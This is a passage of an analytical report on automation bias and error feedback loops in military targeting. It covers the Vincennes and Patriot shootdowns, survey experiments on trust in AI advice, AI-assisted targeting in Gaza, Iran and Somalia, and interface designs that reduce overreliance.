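The mistake about the type of aircraft began with a real instrument reading. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a radio query, and an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The airliner was sending a code that both civilian and military aircraft use. At one console, however, a sailor briefly received a military code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. He had aimed the query at the area around Bandar Abbas, and it would stay there as the airliner flew away unless he moved it by hand. The code may therefore have come from a military plane on the ground.

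The sailor announced an F-14, and the crew labeled the aircraft as one in the system, so his misreading entered the record his colleagues were using. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, but nobody else in the control room questioned the label.

The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. Some 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, another sailor began reporting that the aircraft was descending, though the sailor's own console would have shown it climbing steadily. Medical specialists who assisted the inquiry suggested that the sailor was under stress and so sure of an attack that he misperceived evidence that didn't fit. Three others on watch supported him, but the inquiry did not establish whether they had reached the same conclusion independently.

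The officer who advised the captain on air threats could have checked the altitude on his console. Instead, he passed on the sailors' reports because he had worked with them before and "had no reason to doubt them". The captain relied on this officer because he was following the gunboats on large screens that could not show live altitude. As a result, he was told the wrong altitude while the consoles showed the correct one.

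Later accounts describe this as a case of people overruling a machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the crew rejected this identification, and uses the case to show that algorithm aversion can be as harmful as automation bias.

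The inquiry contradicts them. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of it that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The system supplied altitudes, speeds and codes that the crew had to interpret, so there was no automated identification for them to reject. They gave too much weight to one instrument reading and failed to check another.

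It is also unclear how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it might have been decisive. Crowe thought it probably did not settle the decision, because the aircraft was flying towards the ship, had not answered repeated warnings and was low enough to attack whether it was climbing or descending. Both men were reviewing the conduct of their own forces. Crowe still recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and that a senior officer confirm such reports when the captain was close to firing.

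The error persisted after the engagement. The ship's situation report contradicted the ship's data tapes, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first announced that the plane had been diving. Four witnesses agreed that it had descended, but investigators could correct this account because Aegis had recorded the flight and the operators' button presses.

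### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is the US Army's land-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In its semi-automatic mode, the software identifies and ranks threats, and a person decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets its criteria unless a person stops it.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, the system misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly, and its crew fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, the system misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the resulting attack killed its pilot. An American pilot also attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

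*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two shootdowns as a cascade of human and machine failures, drawing partly on the work of John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot for the Army. According to the paper, an automated aid made the initial error, and an established practice of defaulting to automatic settings helped the error go uncorrected.

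The IFF check could not reliably reveal that a friendly aircraft had been misclassified as an enemy missile, because an aircraft with a faulty transponder also fails to answer a query. A crew that already believed a missile was coming saw the lack of a reply as confirmation.

Even a very accurate classifier can be dangerous when most of the objects it classifies are friendly. Suppose an air-defense battery tracks 10 enemy missiles and 20,000 friendly flights during a war, and its software mistakes one friendly flight in 2,000 for a missile. The software classifies 99.95% of friendly flights correctly, but it raises 10 false alarms alongside the 10 real ones. A crew that approved every alarm would fire at as many friendly aircraft as enemy missiles.

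In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. According to Kahn and colleagues' 2024 report, the board blamed a series of failures, including an operating philosophy, displays and software that did not suit the mission. The Army preferred automatic mode because it was faster. Critics also faulted the training, which emphasised routine drills over developing crews' judgement. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had also encouraged operators to favour "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

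In some of the incidents, however, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target. One researcher quoted in the report describes the operators' attitude as "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". Another argues that a semi-automatic system becomes fully automatic in practice if its staff are poorly trained.

These accounts show that crews approved some of the system's mistakes, but not how often human review caught them. Misclassifications that ended in a shootdown led to inquiries, while those that an operator caught may have left no record.

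### Similar systems, different habits

The Army and the Navy had similar technology but used it differently. Kahn and colleagues' 2024 report compares their practices to show how an organisation can shape its operators' trust:

| | Patriot in the Army | Aegis in the Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Most automatic setting | Fires unless a person stops it | Fires unless a person stops it |
| Normal practice | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several qualified sailors help to identify each target |
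| Training | Emphasis on routine drills | Warnings that the equipment can fail |

The comparison makes it plausible that doctrine and training affect how people respond to a machine. If the technology alone determined their trust, the crews' habits should have been more alike. The comparison does not show which approach causes fewer errors, because that would require knowing how many friendly and hostile tracks each service's crews assessed and how many they got wrong. Patriot crews also faced ballistic missiles, which leave very little time for a decision.

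The Navy training manual that warns about faulty IFF equipment dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner. It may reflect what the Navy learned from the disaster, so it can't establish how the crew had learned to treat their equipment.

The manual also shows why scepticism towards a machine is not always cautious. It tells sailors to seek confirmation from other units if a contact gives no IFF reply. But if time is short and no correct reply arrives, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy". Under this rule, a sailor who distrusts a silent transponder would still treat a friendly aircraft as hostile. A crew's response to missing evidence can therefore matter as much as its trust in the evidence it has.

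### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Accident reports show how an error gets past a crew, but not how often people follow bad advice. To measure this, Horowitz and Kahn gave a simplified identification task to about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

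Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's by looking at features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong. They also varied its description:

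| What varied | Descriptions |
|---|---|
| Source of the advice | An AI algorithm or a human analyst |
| Preparation | "Extensive testing and training", or still in testing and training |

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice, but this figure understates how much the advice influenced them. The choice had two options and the advice was right half the time at random, so it agreed with a person's first answer in about half the rounds. If people seldom changed an answer that the advice agreed with, they changed their answer in about 46% of the rounds where the advice contradicted them.

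The descriptions had a small effect. Saying that the adviser had completed extensive testing and training raised the switching rate by 1.7 percentage points for the AI and 1.6 for the analyst. People switched most often when the adviser was a fully trained human. When the adviser was still in training, they were more willing to listen to the AI than to the analyst.

Horowitz and Kahn predicted that people who knew a little about AI would rely on it most, because a little knowledge can make people overconfident. They combined familiarity with AI, experience using it and two quiz questions into an index. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that people with the lowest scores switched answers on the AI's advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to a peak of 25% at intermediate scores, then fell to 16% at the highest scores.

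The fall at the high end of the curve is less certain than it looks, because few people in the sample knew much about AI. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions fully correctly.

A higher switching rate is not necessarily worse, since some switches correct mistakes. Among participants who had done poorly during practice, those with more AI background seem to have used the algorithm better. When people with little background switched between a right and a wrong answer, about half of the switches were corrections, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most background.

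Many participants also had little reason to trust their own judgment. On average, participants answered 2.65 of the five practice rounds correctly, or 53%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Those who got every practice round wrong later changed their answer on the AI's advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. Relying more on advice after doing badly is a sensible response to feedback, and the difference suggests that skill at the task partly protects people from a machine's errors.

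### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. To test for automation bias, they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

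| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. Its 95% confidence intervals are 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets. Both estimates still include rounds when people's first answer was wrong, so they had no right answer to abandon. If their first answers were about as accurate as their practice answers, the public abandoned roughly a third of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and the cadets roughly a tenth.

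The cadets did better than the public sample, but the study can't establish why. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think military education and exposure to AI may have helped. In their model, however, neither AI background nor practice scores significantly predicted whether someone followed a wrong answer. West Point also selects its students, and the cadets were Americans who had volunteered for a little course credit. The public sample came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before chatbots became widespread. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

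Cadets paid more attention than the public to how well prepared their adviser was. They switched 8.5% of the time for an adviser with extensive testing and training and 4.6% for one still in training, but treated AI and human advisers similarly. The researchers interpret this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In this experiment, though, the adviser's description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Trusting claims about testing would help the cadets only in an organisation that made such claims accurately.

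The paper also gives two different sets of overall switching rates, one with 6.5% for the cadets and 11.6% for the public, and the other with 14% and 23%. The cadets' rate is a little over half of the public's in both sets, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the rates themselves.

The study's evidence on algorithm aversion is much weaker. It reports that cadets rejected the AI's correct advice in 44.4% of all rounds and the public in 45.1%, and concludes that both groups were far more prone to aversion than to automation bias. But the AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so the cadets' rate means they kept their first answer in nearly nine-tenths of the rounds with correct advice. Most of them probably had the right answer already, and the measure appears to count their agreement as rejection.

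A rough adjustment reverses the comparison. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, the AI was right and the cadet wrong in about 60 rounds. Cadets accepted the AI's correction in about half of these, while the public did so in about a fifth of such cases. With so few rounds, the cadets' figure could be far off by chance, but it gives no reason to think that they were especially averse to good advice.

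Cadets are also not yet officers, and evidence from serving personnel is scarce. In their West Point study, Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in the US military by Paul Lushenko. They summarise it as finding that military participants trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of how to use and oversee it. The experiment used a conjoint design, in which people judge hypothetical options whose features vary. Such designs show what makes people say they would trust a system, but not whether those people would notice its mistakes.

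### From a survey to combat

The experiments probably reflect, at least partly, how people respond when a machine contradicts them. People yield often enough for the machine's errors to matter, and those who are better at the task yield less. The percentages are unlikely to carry over to a ship or a missile battery.

The surveys could understate how often crews follow a mistake by a system they have learned to trust, because the advice in the surveys was right only half the time. Military systems usually have to be much more accurate than that before anyone uses them. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in Kahn and colleagues' West Point study, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

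The consequences of a wrong answer also differ. In the surveys, calling a friendly aircraft hostile was no worse than calling a hostile one friendly. Suppose a captain thinks that letting an attack through would be four times as bad as shooting down an innocent aircraft. He should then fire if he thinks the chance of an attack is above 20%, because above that level holding fire has the greater expected harm. A false reading that raises his estimate from 15% to 25% would change his decision, even though he still thinks the aircraft is probably harmless.

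Bode (2025) writes in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that people defer to automated systems more in the high-stress situations typical of war. Survey participants had a few seconds per aircraft, but they worked alone and were not under fire. The captain of the *Vincennes* had to decide whether to believe an officer he trusted, who in turn trusted the sailors he relied on, rather than choose between his own judgement and a machine's. None of the experiments tests what happens to an error as it passes along such a chain.

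These experiments also did not test errors of omission. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so the researchers could not measure what people miss when a system gives no advice. Experience may not help with such errors as much as the cadets' results suggest. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites research by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

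### Too much scepticism

Operators are sometimes safest leaving the machine alone. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) gives the example of F/A-18 jets launched by catapult from an aircraft carrier. During launch, a computer sets the angle the jet needs to clear the deck. Pilots keep their hands off the control stick because correcting the computer makes a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, they must "remain out of the loop" but monitor the launch closely.

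Catapult launches vary little, so engineers can test whether the computer outperforms pilots. Performance at identifying unknown aircraft in a war is harder to test, because the enemy may behave in new ways and the crew may never learn whether they were right. This makes it harder to judge whether scepticism is justified. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is generally more accurate than people, by a margin of 7 percentage points, while the public agreed by a margin of 27. These answers alone don't show that either group is too sceptical or too trusting, because AI is better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

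The evidence that officers reject good advice too often is weaker than the evidence that crews have accepted bad advice. The West Point figures on aversion to automated advice are unreliable, and the *Vincennes* crew had no machine identification to reject. The crew's failure to look at the altitude was still harmful, but it came more from trusting colleagues than from distrusting Aegis.

Patriot crews had to rely on their system against ballistic missiles, which left so little time that waiting for a person's judgement could be fatal. They also had to be ready to question its classifications, because if the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile, the aircraft could be saved only if someone challenged the classification before the battery fired.

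## What does AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, Iran and Somalia show?

People who choose targets for a bombing campaign may have days to review them, whereas a Patriot crew had seconds to question one classification. But the people choosing targets may also have a thousand sites to check and ten-year-old records. Most public evidence on how they use AI comes from journalists' interviews with unnamed officials, so it is much less certain than the experiments described earlier.

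### From sensor to strike and back

"Kill chain" is soldiers' term for the sequence from gathering information to firing a weapon. One step is target nomination, in which an analyst or a program proposes a person or place to attack. The table shows a simplified kill chain.

| Step | What happens | How an error can enter or return |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Satellites, drones, radar and phone intercepts supply data | An image is old, or a phone has changed hands |
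| Nomination | An analyst or a program proposes a target | The program copies an outdated label or matches the wrong person |
| Vetting | Analysts check the intelligence behind the nomination | They consult the database that produced it |
| Approval | Lawyers advise and a commander decides | The file gives a conclusion but omits the doubts |
| Strike | A unit attacks | Civilians have arrived since the last check |
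| Damage assessment | Analysts judge what the strike hit and achieved | They take the target's identity from the nomination |

Damage assessment can't reveal mistakes if analysts judge a strike by the data that prompted it, a problem Annett and Giordano describe. Suppose software nominates 100 men as targets because of whom they phoned, ten of them are not fighters, and strikes kill all 100. If analysts take each man's identity from the file that led to the strike, they record 100 dead fighters and no errors. The men's phones go silent, but that would happen whether or not they were fighters. If engineers later train the software on these records, the training data will include ten civilians labelled as fighters.

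Analysts can judge physical damage more easily than identity. They can confirm from drone footage that a missile destroyed a building on the target list, but they usually can't tell from it whether the building belonged on the list.

### Lavender in Gaza

The most detailed account of software nominating people as targets comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to find suspected militants. The officers said Lavender used surveillance data to rate almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people.

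Intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people on Lavender's lists and concluded that it had correctly identified 90% of them. Officers said that about two weeks into the war, the army allowed them to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and felt that he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

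Lavender marked 37,000 people, so an error rate of 10% would mean that it wrongly marked about 3,700 of them, though the army did not attack everyone on the list. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours. Confirming that a target is male catches a mistake only when the software has marked a woman. If one in 20 of the wrongly marked people were women, the check would remove 185 of the 3,700 mistakes and leave 3,515.

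The true error rate could have been higher than 10%. The staff who checked the sample looked for links with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's civil administration, so a person could count as a correct result without being a fighter. The officers said that Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who used a phone that a militant had once owned. If the staff relied on the same surveillance data as the software, they may also have made some of the same errors.

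The error rate also depended on the army's cutoff score, which one officer said kept changing. Suppose the software is wrong about 5% of the 10,000 highest-rated people and 25% of the next 10,000. If the army doubled its list from 10,000 to 20,000 people to get more targets, the error rate would rise from 5% to 15% with the same software.

The war could also have fed back into the ratings. Abraham cites a book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. The book describes a similar system and suggests frequent changes of phone or address as possible signs of militancy. Bombing and evacuation orders forced most of Gaza's population to move, and people who flee often lose or share phones. A program that used those signs would flag more and more civilians as suspected militants as the war went on, though Abraham's report does not establish that Lavender did so.

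If it did, the army had little chance of noticing. The officers said that, to save time, the army skipped its usual assessment of who had died in strikes on junior militants, and the air force reported only whether it had hit the building. They also said that the army often attacked these men at home and accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each one, so a single wrong name could lead to the deaths of a whole family.

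The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently check whether each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules. It also said it assesses the expected civilian harm of each strike individually.

A database that cross-references intelligence can also produce ratings, so how Lavender is described matters less than what officers did with its output. Records of how long they spent on each name and how many names they rejected would show whether they checked the output independently. Without such records, readers can only weigh the accounts of six officers, who agree but may share a point of view, against the account of an institution defending its conduct.

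### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, reports at least 157 deaths and says the vast majority were children. Iranian state media gave the highest toll, 168 children and 14 teachers, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Two officials told The Intercept (2026) that a preliminary US military inquiry had found that American forces carried out the attack.

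The error began with an outdated entry in an American database. The school had once been inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016, a wall separated the two, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). The school also had its own website, but US intelligence still classified the site as military.

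An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

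CNN later reported that the Pentagon's target-development software had flagged old records for rechecking. A senior officer had to approve a flagged site before it could go on the strike list, according to the Greek news site sofokleous10.gr (2026). Commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", CNN's sources said. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, adds that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first. That order makes sense for missile launchers, which can move within an hour, but it left many buildings with labels that nobody had recently checked.

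Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the attack, and planners had only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets, according to the New Indian Express's retelling of Bloomberg's account of an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. US forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

They used the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted communications, and can propose and rank targets. It also identifies the unit best placed to attack each one, according to a talk by the Pentagon's chief AI officer reported in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes.

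Maven also includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Military Times writes that Claude ranks targets and drafts legal justifications for strikes, but Albergotti says it scans and summarises documents. Neither account shows what, if anything, Claude did with the file on the school.

No published account suggests that software attacked the school without human approval. According to The New Indian Express, the nomination passed through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders, and confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. If five reviewers worked independently and each caught 60% of errors, together they would miss about 1%. If all five trusted the same database entry, the last four might catch nothing that the first had missed. As with the intelligence report on the Chinese ship, later readers received a firm conclusion and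 little reason to question it.

US doctrine treats target vetting, the step that tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, as optional, and it is not known whether US Central Command requested it for these targets. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the site.

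### People or AI?

Three weeks after the strike, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the blame lay with people who had failed to recognise the changes in the satellite images, not with AI. They said the compound was a deliberate target, meaning one that staff select in advance and keep on a list compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets.

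Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that Pentagon investigators found some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on AI, especially on Maven, which the staff expected to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

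Both accounts can be true. People created the outdated record, and other people may have left it unchecked because they thought the software was checking it, which would be an omission error. If Palantir is right that the software was not meant to find such problems, the lack of a warning from Maven was no evidence that the record was accurate, because Maven would have given no warning whether the building was a barracks or a school.

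CNN's report complicates this explanation because it describes software that did warn about old data. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the staff who relied on Maven saw those warnings. The warnings may also have been too common to be useful. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, so a warning about old data could have applied to a large share of the list without showing which sites had changed. Commanders in a hurry would have had reason to dismiss it, as operators do with frequent false alarms. But they could have postponed strikes on flagged buildings, since fixed targets would still be available a week later.

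The evidence supports a limited criticism of AI. Nothing published shows that Maven misidentified a school as a base in an image. Military Times reports that Maven recognises objects correctly about 60% of the time, but that figure is for image recognition and doesn't explain an old label in a database. The stronger charge is that the software carried the old label into a strike plan quickly and gave staff a reason not to check it. That charge rests on officials' descriptions of a report that the public can't read.

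It is harder to judge whether the strike would have happened without AI. Staff working by hand could have chosen the same site from the same list, and it stood next to a real military base. But they would probably have prepared fewer targets for the first day and might not have reached this one.

### What came back from the strike

US analysts normally assess the damage from a strike in three stages. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports for CNN that the military completed the first two within a week of the attack on Minab. Those stages covered basic questions, such as whether the missiles had hit the intended target, and indicated that the US was responsible. In the third stage, analysts review all the relevant images and intelligence, but nobody had ordered that review by early July.

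A US official told Cohen that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which usually does the third-stage review, had supplied the outdated information that Central Command used for the strike. That was a good argument for using an outside investigator, who was less likely to repeat the agency's mistakes or excuse them.

However, an independent investigation can help prevent further errors only if its findings reach the people choosing targets. Cohen's sources said that Central Command shared the investigators' findings with only a handful of officers, although commanders still launching strikes could have used them to avoid similar errors. The feedback loop was incomplete because the military had detected the error but had not passed the information to the people who could act on it.

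The sources suggested a political reason. In 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites did less damage than President Trump claimed. The agency's director later lost his job, and the sources said that senior leaders did not want a repeat. If analysts learn that reporting a failure is dangerous, their assessments will lean towards success, whatever the software does.

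The investigator submitted a first version of the report in April. In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would not release it until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). It was apparently still unpublished in late November.

### Somalia before and after Maven

One strike can show how an error spread, but not whether AI makes such errors more common. An analysis of US strikes in Somalia comes closer to answering that question. The Pentagon's AI programme, Project Maven, began with software that detected people and vehicles in drone footage. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, relies on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson to date Maven's arrival in Somalia to December 2017.

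The investigation compares the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. The last row is the minimum number of deaths divided by the number of strikes.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
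| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

If the average strike had killed as many civilians as before, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for the other 19.

The increase in the share of harmful strikes, from about nine of 64 (14%) to about 31 of 153 (a little over 20%), could be chance. With so few cases, a rise of this size would not be unusual even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

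A before-and-after comparison also can't separate Maven's effect from those of other changes at about the same time, and the rules for strikes had changed a great deal. In March 2017, Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that the new rules made "a huge difference". They took effect nine months before Maven arrived, so the strict rules covered most of the earlier period and none of the later one. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes.

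A fairer baseline would be April to November 2017, after the rules changed but before Maven arrived, although eight months would give few strikes to compare. An even better test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes made without it in the same months. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and The Intercept concedes that establishing AI's role in a large enough sample is "nigh impossible".

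The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That claim is narrower and better supported than the conclusion readers could easily draw from the headline alone, that the software was responsible for the rise. A large improvement should have lowered the number of deaths per strike, which instead rose, although looser rules could have hidden some improvement.

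Maven could also have increased civilian deaths without making any strike less accurate. Its purpose was partly to find more targets. If it succeeded, it led to some of the additional strikes and the deaths they caused.

Shabibi describes such a case in Syria. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group, near the village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. Detecting the vehicle correctly did not establish whether the men inside were enemies, and nobody would have had to decide that if the software had missed them too.

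The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. The Intercept (2019) describes a similarly doubtful assessment in Somalia, where the military classified dead people as terrorists because of unexplained "circumstantial factors". If such classifications are wrong, official records make past strikes look more accurate than they were, and commanders who consult those records have less reason to change how they choose targets.

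### How tempo changes the loop

More nominations leave less time to check each one unless the number of reviewers also grows. Suppose ten reviewers each work ten hours a day, for a total of 100 hours, and 4% of nominations are wrong. This table's figures for the share of errors caught are invented, but they reflect that some checks, such as comparing old and new satellite images, take time.

| Nominations a day | Time for each | Wrong nominations | Share caught | Wrong targets approved |
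|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 hours | 2 | 60% | 0.8 |
| 200 | 30 minutes | 8 | 30% | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 6 minutes | 40 | 10% | 36 |

Nominations rise 20-fold from the top row to the bottom, but the number of wrong targets approved rises 45-fold. Even if better software halved the share of wrong nominations, reviewers on the busiest day would still approve 18 wrong targets.

A faster tempo also means that more strikes happen before an error is corrected. If analysts need a week to discover that a batch of records is out of date, a military carrying out 50 strikes a day would make 350 before it could correct the list, and at 1,000 a day it would make 7,000. In Iran, US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, less than two weeks into the war, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On the first day, there was effectively no feedback, because no damage assessment could have revealed a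 fault in the database in time to save the next target.

The people who could repair the database are often also the ones preparing targets. If they postpone updates to meet a deadline, the next list contains more old records and takes longer to check properly. The Decoder quotes Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, describing targeting as a moribund career field that had withered over two decades. He said that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. If a military then buys software to make up for the shortage, it gets more target nominations without adding people who can reject them.

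Political leaders also set the tempo of AI-assisted targeting. In Iran, they ordered an overwhelming first attack, and the collapse of negotiations shortened the preparations. Software made the order feasible to carry out. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former US official Steven Feldstein says that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. US forces had struck 13,000 targets within a month, but Newsweek's article describes the war as still going on eight months later.

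Judging a campaign by the number of targets hit can create a feedback loop, because leaders see a rising count as progress and ask for more targets. The count rises just as much when a strike hits the wrong building.

### The case that AI can reduce harm

The best argument for AI in targeting is that it can examine evidence people don't have time to review. Albergotti's sources thought AI probably would not have made the mistake at Minab. Computer vision can compare a new satellite image with an old one pixel by pixel and detect a new wall or entrance. According to Albergotti, reviewers who noticed something odd would normally have requested an image comparison, but it is unclear whether anyone requested one for the school.

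As a hypothetical example, suppose ten of 1,000 listed sites have become civilian buildings. A program that makes such comparisons detects nine of them but also flags 99 of the other 990, because a new roof or car park can look like a change of use. Reviewers who spend 30 minutes on each of the 108 flagged sites need 54 hours, whereas checking all 1,000 with the same care would take 500. The program produces eleven false alarms for every changed site it detects, but it lets a small team find most of the errors in the list.

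Teams can use the time that AI saves to check targets more carefully. If software cuts the preparation of a target from ten hours to one, a team with 100 hours can prepare ten targets and spend nine more hours checking each, or prepare 100 targets and check them no better than before. The accounts from Gaza and Iran describe commanders who chose more targets.

Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which can have fewer fatal accidents overall even though each one attracts attention. This is a fair warning against judging a technology by its worst case, but researchers can compare self-driving cars' crashes per mile with those of human drivers. Nobody outside the military can make that kind of comparison for targeting. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus (2026), cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of 13,500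 US strikes in Iran. So even with complete casualty figures from that war, researchers would have few strikes without Maven to compare against.

A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The company has since added tools to Maven for re-examining old intelligence. The tools' value will depend partly on what commanders must do when a warning appears. According to CNN, the Pentagon's software had flagged outdated records before the attack on Minab, but senior officers could still approve the strikes.

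## Which changes to the loop reduce errors?

A change reduces errors in a feedback loop if it helps people overturn more of a machine's wrong outputs without overturning too many right ones, or if it keeps the remaining errors out of the information that people and software use next. Researchers have run many experiments on how to present a machine's advice, far fewer on changes to training data, and almost none on changes to how organisations write and store reports. The case for the last two kinds of change therefore rests more on reasoning than on trials.

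### Judging before seeing the advice

A doctor who records her own reading of a scan before she sees the software's has to look at the scan properly. If the two readings differ, she has a reason to look again. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process*, Agudo and colleagues (2024) tested whether the order of these steps matters by asking people to judge defendants with help from a supposed AI. Wrong advice did more damage when people saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards.

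Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways to keep people from accepting an AI's suggestions too quickly, which they call cognitive forcing. They asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal so that it had fewer carbohydrates but a similar flavour. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to click to request it. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away, but they still followed some of them. The designs that helped most got the worst ratings. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

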